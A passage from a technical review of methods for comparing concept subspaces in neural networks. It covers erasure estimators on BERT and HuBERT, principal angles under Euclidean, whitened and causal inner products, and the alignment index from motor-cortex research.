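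Two perpendicular subspaces can pass the same intervention test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with three hidden units. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second affects the output but normally doesn't vary, and the third does both. Swapping activations along the sum of the first two units moves variation from the first into the second, which changes the output exactly as swapping the third unit does. The projection overlap between these two directions is 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute how to interpret dormant pathways like the one through the second unit, but the test doesn't identify a unique subspace under any of these interpretations.

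### Gender and profession in BERT

The most direct comparison of estimators comes from Naowarat and colleagues, who tested five on the same activations. They leave out DAS because it is unclear how to apply it to the models they study. They score each concept subspace with linear classifiers:

- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of predicting the concept from what remains after removing the subspace.
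- Purity is the error rate of predicting a second concept from inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate of predicting the second concept from what remains.

High retention and purity are good, as are low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues estimate the subspace on one set of data, train the classifiers on a second and test them on a third. Earlier work often estimated the subspace and trained the classifiers on the same data, which guarantees that LEACE has no leakage.

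The first experiment uses short biographies, each labelled with one of 2 genders and one of 28 professions and represented by one 768-dimensional BERT vector. The table gives percentages, and "best" is the best possible value of each score given the full activations.

| Estimator | Gender: retention / leakage | Gender: purity / interference | Profession: retention / leakage | Profession: purity / interference |
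|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 99.1 / 53.5 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 46.5 / 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 70.0 / 25.5 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 13.5 / 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 26.6 / 0.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 / 58.2 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 0.8 / 14.8 |
| Label covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 70.0 / 26.5 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 0.8 / 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 70.0 / 26.5 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 26.6 / 15.1 |
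| Random directions | 60.3 / 99.1 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 4.6 / 0.9 |

A classifier can predict gender with 99 per cent accuracy from any of the five estimators' subspaces, so telling the estimators apart requires measuring leakage as well as retention. After removing the logistic-regression subspace, a new classifier still predicts gender with 98.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent after LEACE and 53.5 per cent for always guessing the more common gender.

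The pattern matches the two-feature example. LEACE has almost the same retention and purity as LDA, because both use the same coordinates, and almost the same leakage and interference as label covariance, because both delete the same span. LEACE and label covariance give identical subspaces, so all the principal angles between them are zero. But in the profession columns, a classifier predicts gender with an error of 0.8 per cent from the orthogonal projection and 26.6 per cent from the oblique one.

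The interference scores are also asymmetric. Erasing profession with LEACE raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent, while erasing gender raises the error in predicting profession only from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the two subspaces overlap, and that removing one gender dimension is too small a change to reveal the overlap.

Training BERT further to predict professions widened the gap between estimators. Average retention for gender over five trained copies was 95.9 per cent for LDA and LEACE but 72.9 per cent for label covariance. Average leakage was 94.1 per cent for LDA, 68.5 per cent for LEACE and 67.8 per cent for label covariance. A researcher who used only label covariance might conclude that training had moved gender out of a one-dimensional subspace, but with LDA they would find that it could still be read from one.

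### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second experiment uses HuBERT, a speech model that produces one activation for each short frame of audio. Naowarat and colleagues compared phones, the individual sounds of speech, with speaker identity at layer 11. They estimated the subspaces from recordings of 40 speakers, then trained and tested the classifiers on 40 others. All the data used the same 39 phone classes.

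| Estimator | Phones: retention / leakage | Phones: purity / interference | Speakers: retention / leakage | Speakers: purity / interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 87.8 / 7.8 | 97.3 / 20.1 | 79.9 / 2.7 | 92.2 / 12.2 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 / 85.6 | 93.1 / 22.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 | 73.8 / 12.4 |
| LDA | 82.5 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 22.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 | 88.3 / 12.4 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 / 29.6 | 94.6 / 21.1 | 18.1 / 54.3 | 38.7 / 12.5 |
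| Label covariance | 76.6 / 29.6 | 94.8 / 21.1 | 18.0 / 54.4 | 39.4 / 12.5 |
| LEACE | 82.6 / 29.6 | 94.3 / 21.2 | 48.9 / 54.4 | 88.3 / 12.5 |
| Random directions | 57.9 / 87.6 | 92.5 / 22.5 | 7.5 / 77.4 | 42.3 / 12.4 |

For phones, LEACE has fairly high retention and much lower leakage than the classifiers, although its leakage of 29.6 per cent is well above the 7.8 per cent that guessing the most common phone would give. For speakers, every estimator does badly on both scores, because the directions that distinguish the first 40 speakers are poor at distinguishing the next 40. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the LEACE subspace from the same speakers and data as the classifiers, leakage fell to 2.7 per cent, the best possible value.

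They then estimated speaker subspaces from 1,172 speakers and varied the rank. The last column gives the overlap expected by chance between two uniformly random subspaces of that rank in HuBERT's 768 dimensions.

| Rank | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 | 0.26 |
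| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 | 0.65 |
| 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 0.78 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 | 0.91 |

Using 1,172 speakers instead of 40 raises retention at rank 40 from 48.9 to 60.9 per cent. Raising the rank continues to increase retention and reduce leakage, but the subspace also captures more phone information, and purity falls at every step. At rank 500, leakage is only 6.9 per cent, but any two subspaces of that size must share at least 232 dimensions. Principal angles are therefore not very informative about a speaker subspace large enough to contain speaker identity.

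Naowarat and colleagues repeated the analysis across HuBERT's layers, using only LEACE. Phone retention was close to its best value in every layer. Speaker retention was higher in early layers, but so was speaker leakage, and no layer had a speaker subspace with both high retention and low leakage.

### Several subspaces for one concept

Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have no unique subspace, because activations can hold information redundantly. They infer this from leakage and don't measure angles, but some angles can be worked out from their scores. After they remove the logistic-regression subspace, a classifier still predicts gender with 98.7 per cent accuracy, using only directions perpendicular to that subspace. BERT therefore has two perpendicular subspaces that each identify gender almost perfectly, and their projection overlap is 0.

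Their results for the fine-tuned BERT are more extreme. A classifier predicts profession with 84.1 per cent accuracy from all 768 dimensions, and with the same accuracy on average from random 28-dimensional subspaces. Two random subspaces of that size overlap by about 0.04, yet each holds as much linear information about profession as the whole space.

Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, shows the same redundancy. It trains a classifier, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds on part of speech in BERT, which deleted 360 of 768 dimensions, and classifiers still beat the majority-class guess. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions to prevent this. Deleting part of speech harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with the iterative method and at layer 11 with LEACE.

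Some subspaces are unique once they are defined precisely enough. One is the span of the centred class averages, which Belrose and colleagues proved every successful linear eraser must delete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label. SPLINCE must still delete that span, so it can differ from LEACE only in what it does with the rest of the space.

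Tang and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for the read-out subspace. They assume that each task's label is a linear function of a shared low-dimensional subspace plus noise. The best linear predictors for all the tasks then determine that subspace, though not the axes within it, provided that activations vary in every direction and the tasks together use every dimension of the subspace. If one coordinate exactly copies another, activations no longer vary in every direction, so a predictor can use either copy. If the copy is only approximate, the best predictor is still unique in theory, but many others do almost as well, so other read-out subspaces can be nearly as good.

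### What it means for a subspace to move

A low overlap between layers 8 and 20 can therefore arise without any change in how the model represents the concept. Probes trained at the two layers might simply pick different copies of the same information. Changes in unrelated variation can have the same effect. Suppose the class difference is (1, 0) at both layers, but the covariance between the two coordinates is 0.9 at layer 8 and −0.9 at layer 20. The read-out directions are (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9), which are 84 degrees apart:

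| Comparison | Projection overlap |
|---|---|
| Class difference, layer 8 against layer 20 | 1 |
| Read-out direction, layer 8 against layer 20 | 0.01 |
| Class difference against read-out direction, at either layer | 0.55 |

The concept moves activations in the same direction at both layers, but the best direction for reading it has changed. Saying that "the concept subspace moved" doesn't specify which of these directions is meant. The reverse can also happen. With the same two covariances, class differences of (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) both give a read-out direction of (1, 0), so LDA would show no change and centroid PCA would show a large one.

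Different estimators can also place a concept's first appearance at different layers. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. DAS located the answer at the last token by layer 18, but probes for a circular arrangement of the answers didn't reliably find one there until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues showed that at layer 18 the model holds an ordinary sum, such as 14, which it later converts to a month, so the two estimators were detecting successive representations of the answer.

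### Comparing layers with two estimators

These problems suggest a test for any claim that a subspace changed between layers:

1. Choose one estimator and use it at every layer, with the same rank, regularisation and projection.
2. Compute the overlap between the layers.
3. Repeat with a second estimator of a different kind.
4. Compute the overlap between the two estimators within each layer, and compare it with the overlap between layers.

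A second estimation method is a useful check only if it can give a different subspace from the first. At full rank, centroid PCA, label covariance and the left singular vectors of LEACE all give the span of the class averages, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result. Centroid PCA and LDA are a better pair. DAS can serve as a third method if it is run from several random starting points, since Geiger and colleagues report only the best of three runs and a single run wouldn't show whether other runs find the same subspace.

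If the subspaces from two layers overlap by 0.2 under both estimators, and the subspaces from the two estimators overlap by 0.8 within each layer, the difference between layers is much larger than the choice of method could explain. If the layers overlap by 0.6 and the estimators by 0.5, switching methods changes the subspace more than switching layers does, so the data don't support a claim that the concept moved. When one estimator shows a change and the other doesn't, as in the table above, a claim of change should specify which quantity changed.

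Comparing the change across layers with the gap between estimators can be too strict a test. Class differences and read-out directions may be far apart at every layer for reasons unrelated to depth, so a real change in the class averages could look small beside that gap. A claim about one estimator, such as "the span of the weekday averages rotated", only needs to be checked against the split-half ceiling, which separates a real change from sampling noise. The estimators need to agree when the claim is about the concept itself.

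A researcher can also measure retention and leakage across layers by estimating the subspace at layer 8, then training one classifier on the part of the layer 20 activations inside that subspace and another on the part outside it. High retention and low leakage would mean that the layer-8 subspace still contains the concept at layer 20, whatever the angle between the two layers' estimates. If both scores are high, layer 20 has information about the concept both inside and outside the layer-8 subspace, and a low overlap may only reflect which copy the estimator found.

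## Inner products, anisotropy and whitening

In the two-feature example, the class difference (1, 0) and the read-out direction (1, −0.9) are 42 degrees apart under the usual rule for measuring angles and 0 degrees apart under another. Every principal angle depends on which rule is used, and the usual one is only a default.

### Principal angles under any inner product

An inner product turns two vectors into a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The Euclidean inner product is x^T y. More generally, every positive-definite matrix M, meaning a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues, defines an inner product x^T M y. Under it, the length of x is √(x^T M x), and the cosine between x and y is x^T M y divided by the product of their lengths.

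Knyazev and Argentati define principal angles for any such M:

1. Find a basis U of the first subspace that is orthonormal under M, so that U^T M U = I.
2. Do the same for the second subspace to get V.
3. Compute the singular values of U^T M V. Their arccosines are the angles.

An equivalent method is to find a matrix W with W^T W = M, multiply all the spanning vectors by W and run the ordinary algorithm. SciPy's `subspace_angles` function accepts only the two sets of vectors, so it requires this method. Knyazev's `subspacea` function accepts M as a third argument, either as a matrix or as a function that multiplies by M.

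If M is the inverse of [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], then M is proportional to [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], so the cosine between the two coordinate axes under M is −0.9. As lines, the axes are about 26 degrees apart under M, although the Euclidean angle between them is 90 degrees.

No other perpendicular pair ends up further from perpendicular under this M. If κ is the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, the cosine under M between two Euclidean-perpendicular vectors can reach (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is 0.9 here because κ is 19. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) lists far larger ratios for language models, from 2,600 to 284,000 for the vectors that 18 models use to score output tokens. Even at 2,600, some perpendicular directions end up about 2 degrees apart.

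*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves containment and the dimension of the intersection, so these are the same under every M, and an angle of exactly 0 stays 0. Only rotation, shifting and uniform scaling preserve principal angles and the distances built from them, so these depend on the inner product but not on its overall scale.

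### Anisotropy in language models

The choice of M matters mainly because activations vary more in some directions than in others. This anisotropy has two parts. Activations can share a large common mean, and a few directions can hold much of the variance around that mean.

Suppose that one of 768 coordinates is always 50 and the other 767 vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Any two activations then have a cosine of about 0.77. Subtracting the mean reduces the typical cosine to about 0. If the large coordinate instead varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 50, subtracting the mean changes nothing, and that coordinate still dominates most cosines.

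Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders are also spread unevenly. The eigenvalues of their covariance fall off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, so a correction that works at layer 12 may not work at layer 2.

Acharya and colleagues measured how variance is spread across the principal directions of the unembedding vectors, one per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's unembedding vector with the final activation is the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. In eight models, the top 10 per cent of principal directions hold 26 to 40 per cent of the variance, and the bottom 10 per cent hold 1.5 to 2.6 per cent. In Gemma-2-9B, the top 10 per cent hold about 52 per cent. These figures describe the unembedding vectors, and the variance of the activations may be more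 or less uneven.

### Why an uncentred subspace looks shared

As in the comparison of unsafe-content categories, an SVD without centring makes the mean one of the leading directions. Suppose the seven weekday averages lie on one circle and the twelve month averages on another, both of radius 1 around the same mean of length 10. The circles are in perpendicular planes, and the mean is perpendicular to both. For weekdays, the singular value for the mean is 26.5, and the two for the circle are 1.87.

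At rank 2, each uncentred subspace contains the mean and one axis of its circle. The projection overlap is 0.5, about a thousand times the chance value in 4,096 dimensions, although the concepts share only the mean. At rank 3 the overlap is 0.33. The smallest angle is 0 at both ranks, as it would be for any other pair of concepts with the same mean.

The choice of mean can also affect the measured overlap. If a researcher subtracts the pooled mean of two contexts from all activations, each context keeps an offset from that mean. The two offsets point in opposite directions along the same line, so both subspaces can include that line. Subtracting each context's own mean avoids this, but it also discards any difference in location between the contexts, which a study can report separately as the distance between the two means.

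Centring matters for probes too. Acharya and colleagues trained logistic regression on uncentred final-layer activations and averaged over 99 per cent accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma-2-9B, the same method performed exactly at chance for 21 of 26 concepts. They suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted with the model's normalisation, and excluded that model's probes.

### The case for the Euclidean metric

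A better reason than convenience for using the Euclidean metric, M = I, is that many networks compute Euclidean lengths of the residual stream. Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models do this through RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before each attention part and each multilayer perceptron. Adjusting the weights can preserve the normalised computation when the whole stream is rotated or uniformly scaled, but not when it is stretched unevenly.

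The argument fails inside attention heads. A head compares tokens by taking dot products of query and key vectors. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. The angles among keys can therefore change while the model behaves the same. Subspaces of the residual stream don't have this problem, so Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison of attention heads is unaffected.

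A few high-variance directions can still dominate Euclidean angles. Suppose two unit vectors each have a component of 0.8 along one shared direction with variance 100, and a component of 0.6 along a private direction with variance 1. Their Euclidean cosine is 0.64. Rescaling every direction to variance 1 shrinks the shared component to 0.08, and the cosine falls to 0.02.

### Inverse activation covariance

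This rescaling is whitening, and its metric is M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. The metric measures the difference between two activations in units of the ordinary variation along the direction of that difference. A step of length 1 is therefore longer under M in directions where activations vary little than in directions where they vary a lot.

The main difficulty is estimating Σ⁻¹, since it gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions and Σ is estimated from 16,384 activations. The sample variances along the estimated principal components will range from about 0.25 to 2.25, so whitening gives some directions about nine times the weight of others purely because of sampling noise. With fewer activations than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse.

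The standard remedy is a ridge, a small constant added to every variance before inverting. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions at each layer of a model, using a covariance from 600 activations and a ridge of 0.001. In a space with more than 599 dimensions, those activations have no variance in some directions, so the ridge alone sets the weight there, at 1/0.001 = 1,000. The reported cosines could change considerably with a different ridge or more prompts.

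### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't single out the Euclidean metric. A model's output probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation λ and the unembedding vectors γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A^(−T)λ, the inverse transpose of A times λ, leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the angles between the γ vectors.

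"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes using a causal inner product as the metric, meaning one under which the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts are always perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary freely while the other stays fixed. French versus English and male versus female are separable, since the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

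Testing every pair of concepts is impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If a word is picked uniformly from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γ^T Σ_γ⁻¹ γ′,

where Σ_γ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption concerns the vocabulary list and not running text, in which unrelated concepts often correlate.

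The assumption makes the scores of separable concepts uncorrelated across the vocabulary but leaves the variance of each score free, so it doesn't fully determine the formula. The formula sets all those variances to 1 by convention. Other values would give other causal inner products, with different angles between concepts that are not separable.

### Differences and weights transform differently

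Both covariance metrics involve a change of coordinates, which transforms a concept subspace made of activation differences differently from one made of probe weights. If every activation h becomes Ah, a difference δ between two activations becomes Aδ. A probe's output w^T h stays the same only if its new weights w′ satisfy w′^T A h = w^T h, so w′ = A^(−T)w. Unembedding vectors transform like probe weights because the model uses them the same way, to read a number from an activation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair of maps to place tokens and contexts in one space.

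Whitening uses A = Σ^(−1/2), which multiplies differences by Σ^(−1/2) and weights by Σ^(1/2). In the two-feature example, w = Σ⁻¹δ, so the whitened weights are Σ^(1/2)Σ⁻¹δ = Σ^(−1/2)δ. This equals the whitened difference, so the angle between them drops from 42 degrees to 0. Multiplying the weights by Σ^(−1/2) instead, as if they were activations, would give an angle of 12 degrees.

Each metric therefore has two forms, and one is the inverse of the other:

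| Metric | M for activation differences | M for probe weights and unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | I | I |
| Inverse activation covariance | Σ⁻¹ | Σ |
| Causal inner product | Σ_γ | Σ_γ⁻¹ |

Under Σ, the cosine between two probe directions is the correlation between the probes' outputs across activations. Under Σ_γ, the cosine between two activation differences is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes they cause. Two activation differences are perpendicular under the causal metric when the tokens that the first favours are no more or less likely than other tokens to be favoured by the second.

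Yao and colleagues prove that no single rule turns weights into activation differences consistently under every change of coordinates, so an inner product is needed to convert between them. They point to work that uses ordinary cosine to compare probe weights with steering vectors, which are activation differences added to a model to change its behaviour. This comparison is valid only as a statement about the Euclidean metric. Refitting a penalised probe on whitened activations also doesn't give the transformed weights, because the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector.

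Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product maps each concept's unembedding direction to its activation direction. If γ_W is the unembedding direction of concept W, then Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W is the activation direction that changes W without affecting concepts separable from it. The theorem requires enough separable concepts to span the space. It covers only the last layer's output, so it doesn't justify using Σ_γ at layer 8.

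### Whitening each layer by its own covariance

When two layers are whitened separately to make them comparable, the angle between their subspaces is not well defined, because many matrices whiten the same data. If W whitens the data, so does QW for any rotation Q, and *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves the corresponding result for canonical correlation analysis. If the same W is applied to both subspaces, the choice of Q doesn't change the angle. With a separate W for each layer, the two rotations don't cancel, so the angle depends on which whitening matrix the software returns.

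In the earlier example, layers 8 and 20 have the same class difference, (1, 0), but opposite correlations between the coordinates, 0.9 and −0.9. Four ways of measuring the angle between the layers give:

| Change of coordinates | Angle between the layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0° |
| Symmetric square root, Σ^(−1/2), for each layer | 64° |
| Inverse Cholesky factor for each layer | 52° |
| Principal components scaled to variance 1, for each layer | 0° or 26° |

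The last row has two values because the signs of principal components are arbitrary. All three forms of whitening are standard, and each gives both layers' data equal variance in every direction.

Using a single pooled metric for both subspaces, based on the average of the two layers' centred covariances, avoids the problem. In this example the average is the identity matrix, so the angle is 0. The drawback is that neither layer's data is then white on its own. The residual stream also usually grows with depth. If activations at layer 20 are ten times as large as at layer 8, their variances are 100 times as large, and the average is almost entirely layer 20's covariance. Dividing each covariance by its trace before averaging gives the layers equal influence.

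Whitening each layer separately and then finding the best rotation between them is also well defined. For matched prompts, this is essentially canonical correlation analysis, which tests whether one layer's representation is a linear function of the other's.

Per-layer whitening is not a problem when both directions come from the same layer, as in the study with 600 activations. The cosine in that study falls from 0.47 at layer 0 to about 0 at layer 9 and −0.23 at layer 30. Each value is well defined, but the trend across layers reflects changes in both the directions and the metric.

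Yao and colleagues object more broadly to moving a direction between layers just because both layers have d coordinates. The shared coordinates of the residual stream partly answer this objection, because they make it reasonable to ask whether the model still stores a concept in the same place. But they don't guarantee that later layers use that place for the same purpose.

### Objections to the causal inner product

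The sharpest criticism of whitening is that it makes nearly everything perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran experiments from Park and colleagues' follow-up work on Gemma-2B with categories that should have behaved differently. Words for joy appeared perpendicular to the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", showed the same pattern as animals and mammals, as did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

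They explain that if a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy of categories would satisfy the predicted relations. Real vocabularies are larger, but random directions in d dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√d, or 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so causal inner products are near zero by default. This weakens the inference in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) that concepts with near-zero causal inner products are approximately separable. Values well away from zero are more informative.

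A reader commenting on the post questions how much the rerun establishes. The original figure uses an "animal" direction computed from words that include the mammals, so mammals would score high on both axes under any metric. Any category and subcategory, sensible or not, would produce the same pattern. If so, the figure is poor evidence for the theory, and reproducing it with nonsense words is equally poor evidence against the metric.

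*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds a better control. It tests whether the step from a parent concept to its child, such as from animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the parent. In Gemma 2B the two are close to perpendicular, but clearly less so when the parents are shuffled, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern also appears in a model of word co-occurrence alone, so it needn't reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The results are similar with and without whitening, which suggests that the metric doesn't produce the pattern.

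*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides evidence for the metric, because autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembeddings produced features with no coherent meaning. But whitening could help an autoencoder train simply by evening out the variance, even if the particular directions in Σ_γ meant nothing. Distinguishing these two explanations requires a control that keeps the variances and changes the directions.

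### A matched-spectrum test in 17 models

Acharya and colleagues ran such a control when mapping concept vectors from one language to another within a model, for example from English to French. Their baseline was Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best matches two sets of points. The whitened version multiplies the vectors by Σ^(−1/2) for the source language, rotates them, and undoes the whitening with the target language's covariance. The control replaces each covariance with one that has the same eigenvalues but randomly oriented eigenvectors.

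Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain Procrustes in 50.3 per cent of cases and fake whitening in 51.0 per cent (p = 0.95). For the three pairs without English, the figures were 49.2 and 50.9 per cent. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the eigenvectors of Σ_γ add nothing, and that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions.

Two things limit this conclusion. Neither version improved on plain Procrustes by more than chance, so there was no benefit from whitening for the control to explain. All runs also used a single ridge value, 0.1, and if that is large compared with most eigenvalues, both whitenings would be close to no whitening.

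The third and most serious limit is that the paper's formula multiplies the concept vectors, which are differences between activations, by Σ_γ^(−1/2). Under Park and colleagues' transformation rule, that map is for unembedding vectors, and activations need Σ_γ^(1/2). The result is therefore evidence against one kind of whitened alignment, but only indirect evidence about the causal inner product.

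The same study reports that concept directions lean away from the high-variance part of the unembedding spectrum. For each direction, it orders the eigenvectors from most to least variance and compares the cumulative share of the direction's squared length with the cumulative share of variance. The signed area between this curve and the diagonal is negative if the direction leans towards low-variance eigenvectors. The average area is −0.28, and it is negative for all 17 models.

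Random directions also score negative, because they spread their length evenly while the variance is concentrated. On average, concepts score only 0.08 lower than random directions, and they lean further into the tail in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions are two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Probe weights add little support, averaging −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B compared with −0.175 for random directions.

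Differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", instead tend towards high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues interpret this contrast as a rotation of meaning into low-variance directions as the model processes text. Park and colleagues' theorem suggests another explanation. If the activation direction is Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W, each component of γ_W is divided by the variance along the corresponding eigenvector. A concept with equal components along eigenvectors of variance 4 and 0.25 would then have an activation direction 16 times as strong along the second. The causal inner product therefore roughly predicts the contrast. Comparing Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W with the measured activation difference for each concept would test this prediction directly.

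### Choosing a metric for a comparison

Yao and colleagues reduce the dispute between Park and Golechha to the question of which inner product supports the claim of perpendicularity. The same question applies to every overlap score, and a study can answer it with a few explicit steps:

1. Subtract each context's own mean.
2. Choose one M for the whole comparison, and report the data and the ridge behind it.
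3. Use the form of M that matches the subspace, whether it consists of activation differences or probe weights.
4. Recompute the chance overlap and the split-half ceiling under the same M.
5. Repeat with the Euclidean metric, and with an M that has the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

Step 4 is simpler with M = Σ⁻¹. Random subspaces drawn from the data's covariance are uniformly distributed after whitening, so their mean overlap is again max(k, l)/d.

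If the overlap is high under the Euclidean metric and near chance after whitening, the subspaces share mainly high-variance directions, which many unrelated concepts may share too. The opposite pattern means that they share mainly low-variance directions. PCA drops these directions first, and they are the hardest to estimate from a small sample, so judging whether the overlap is real requires the split-half ceiling.

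## Variance-weighted alignment indices

Principal angles count every direction of a subspace equally, so a direction that holds 60 per cent of the variance contributes as much to the projection overlap as one that holds 1 per cent. Whitening changes the metric so that directions with little variance count for more. Variance-weighted scores keep the Euclidean metric and weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

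### The alignment index

The alignment index is the share of one condition's variance that another condition's top subspace captures, divided by the most that any subspace of that rank could capture. Elsayed and colleagues introduced it to compare two phases of activity in motor cortex. Let C_A be the covariance of the activations in condition A, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let the columns of D_B be the top k principal components of condition B. The index is

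Tr(D_B^T C_A D_B) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ).

The numerator is the variance that remains after projecting A's activations onto B's subspace. The denominator is the variance that A's top k components capture, which is the most that any k-dimensional subspace can capture. The index therefore runs from 0 to 1.

Let aᵢ be the share of squared length that A's i-th component keeps when projected onto B's subspace. The projection overlap is (a₁ + … + aₖ)/k, and the numerator of the alignment index is λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … over all d components. The two scores are equal if A has equal variance along its top k components and none along the others.

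Suppose two conditions have these variances along three perpendicular axes:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Condition B | 1 | 0 | 9 |

At rank 2, A's subspace is span(e₁, e₂) and B's is span(e₁, e₃). They share e₁ and are otherwise perpendicular, so the projection overlap is 0.5 in either order. But B's subspace captures 9 of A's 10 units of variance, an index of 0.9, while A's subspace captures only 1 of B's 10 units, an index of 0.1. Averaging the two indices gives 0.5 and hides this difference, so a study should report both.

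### Preparation and movement in motor cortex

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether the brain prepares a movement in the same subspace it uses to carry it out. Two monkeys saw a target in one of eight positions, waited for a signal and reached for the target. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, so the activity space had one axis per neuron. They compared a 300-millisecond window during the wait with another that began 50 milliseconds before the movement.

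Most neurons were active in both windows, but the correlation between two neurons during preparation explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their correlation during movement. The top ten movement components captured very little of the preparatory variance, and the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. The index was significantly lower than for random subspaces drawn from the data's own covariance, and lower than in simulations of four published models of motor cortex (P < 0.001).

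In three of the models, the preparatory dimensions lie wholly or partly inside the movement dimensions, so the movement subspace would capture much of the preparatory variance even if the preparatory subspace captured little of the movement variance. A low index for preparatory variance in the movement subspace is therefore evidence against containment, but a low index in the other direction would not be.

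Elsayed and colleagues also searched for two exactly perpendicular subspaces that captured as much variance as possible. Two preparatory dimensions captured 68 and 70 per cent of the preparatory variance in the two monkeys, and four movement dimensions captured 66 and 73 per cent of the movement variance. A linear map from the preparatory state predicted the movement state with R² values of 0.95 and 0.97. With eight reach directions, the fit had few data points, but the map also predicted directions left out of the fitting.

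An alignment index near zero shows that two conditions use different directions, but the conditions can still carry the same information. This arrangement has been called "orthogonal but linked".

Later models reproduce the separation. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) obtains it from a circuit that prepares movements optimally, and *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (2023) finds an index well below the random value in both recordings and simulations. But *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020), which studied eye movements that follow a moving target, found only a partial change of dimensions between preparation and movement.

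### Variance outside the top components

The numerator of the alignment index includes A's variance outside its own top k components, which can raise the index for unrelated subspaces. If A varies equally in every direction, every k-dimensional subspace captures the same amount of its variance, so the index is always 1.

If B's subspace is uniformly random, the expected index is k/(ds), where s is the share of A's variance in A's top k components. For k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 0.0035 if s is 0.7 and 0.049 if s is 0.05. The index can therefore change between layers because A's variance became more or less concentrated, even if the relative orientation of the subspaces stayed the same.

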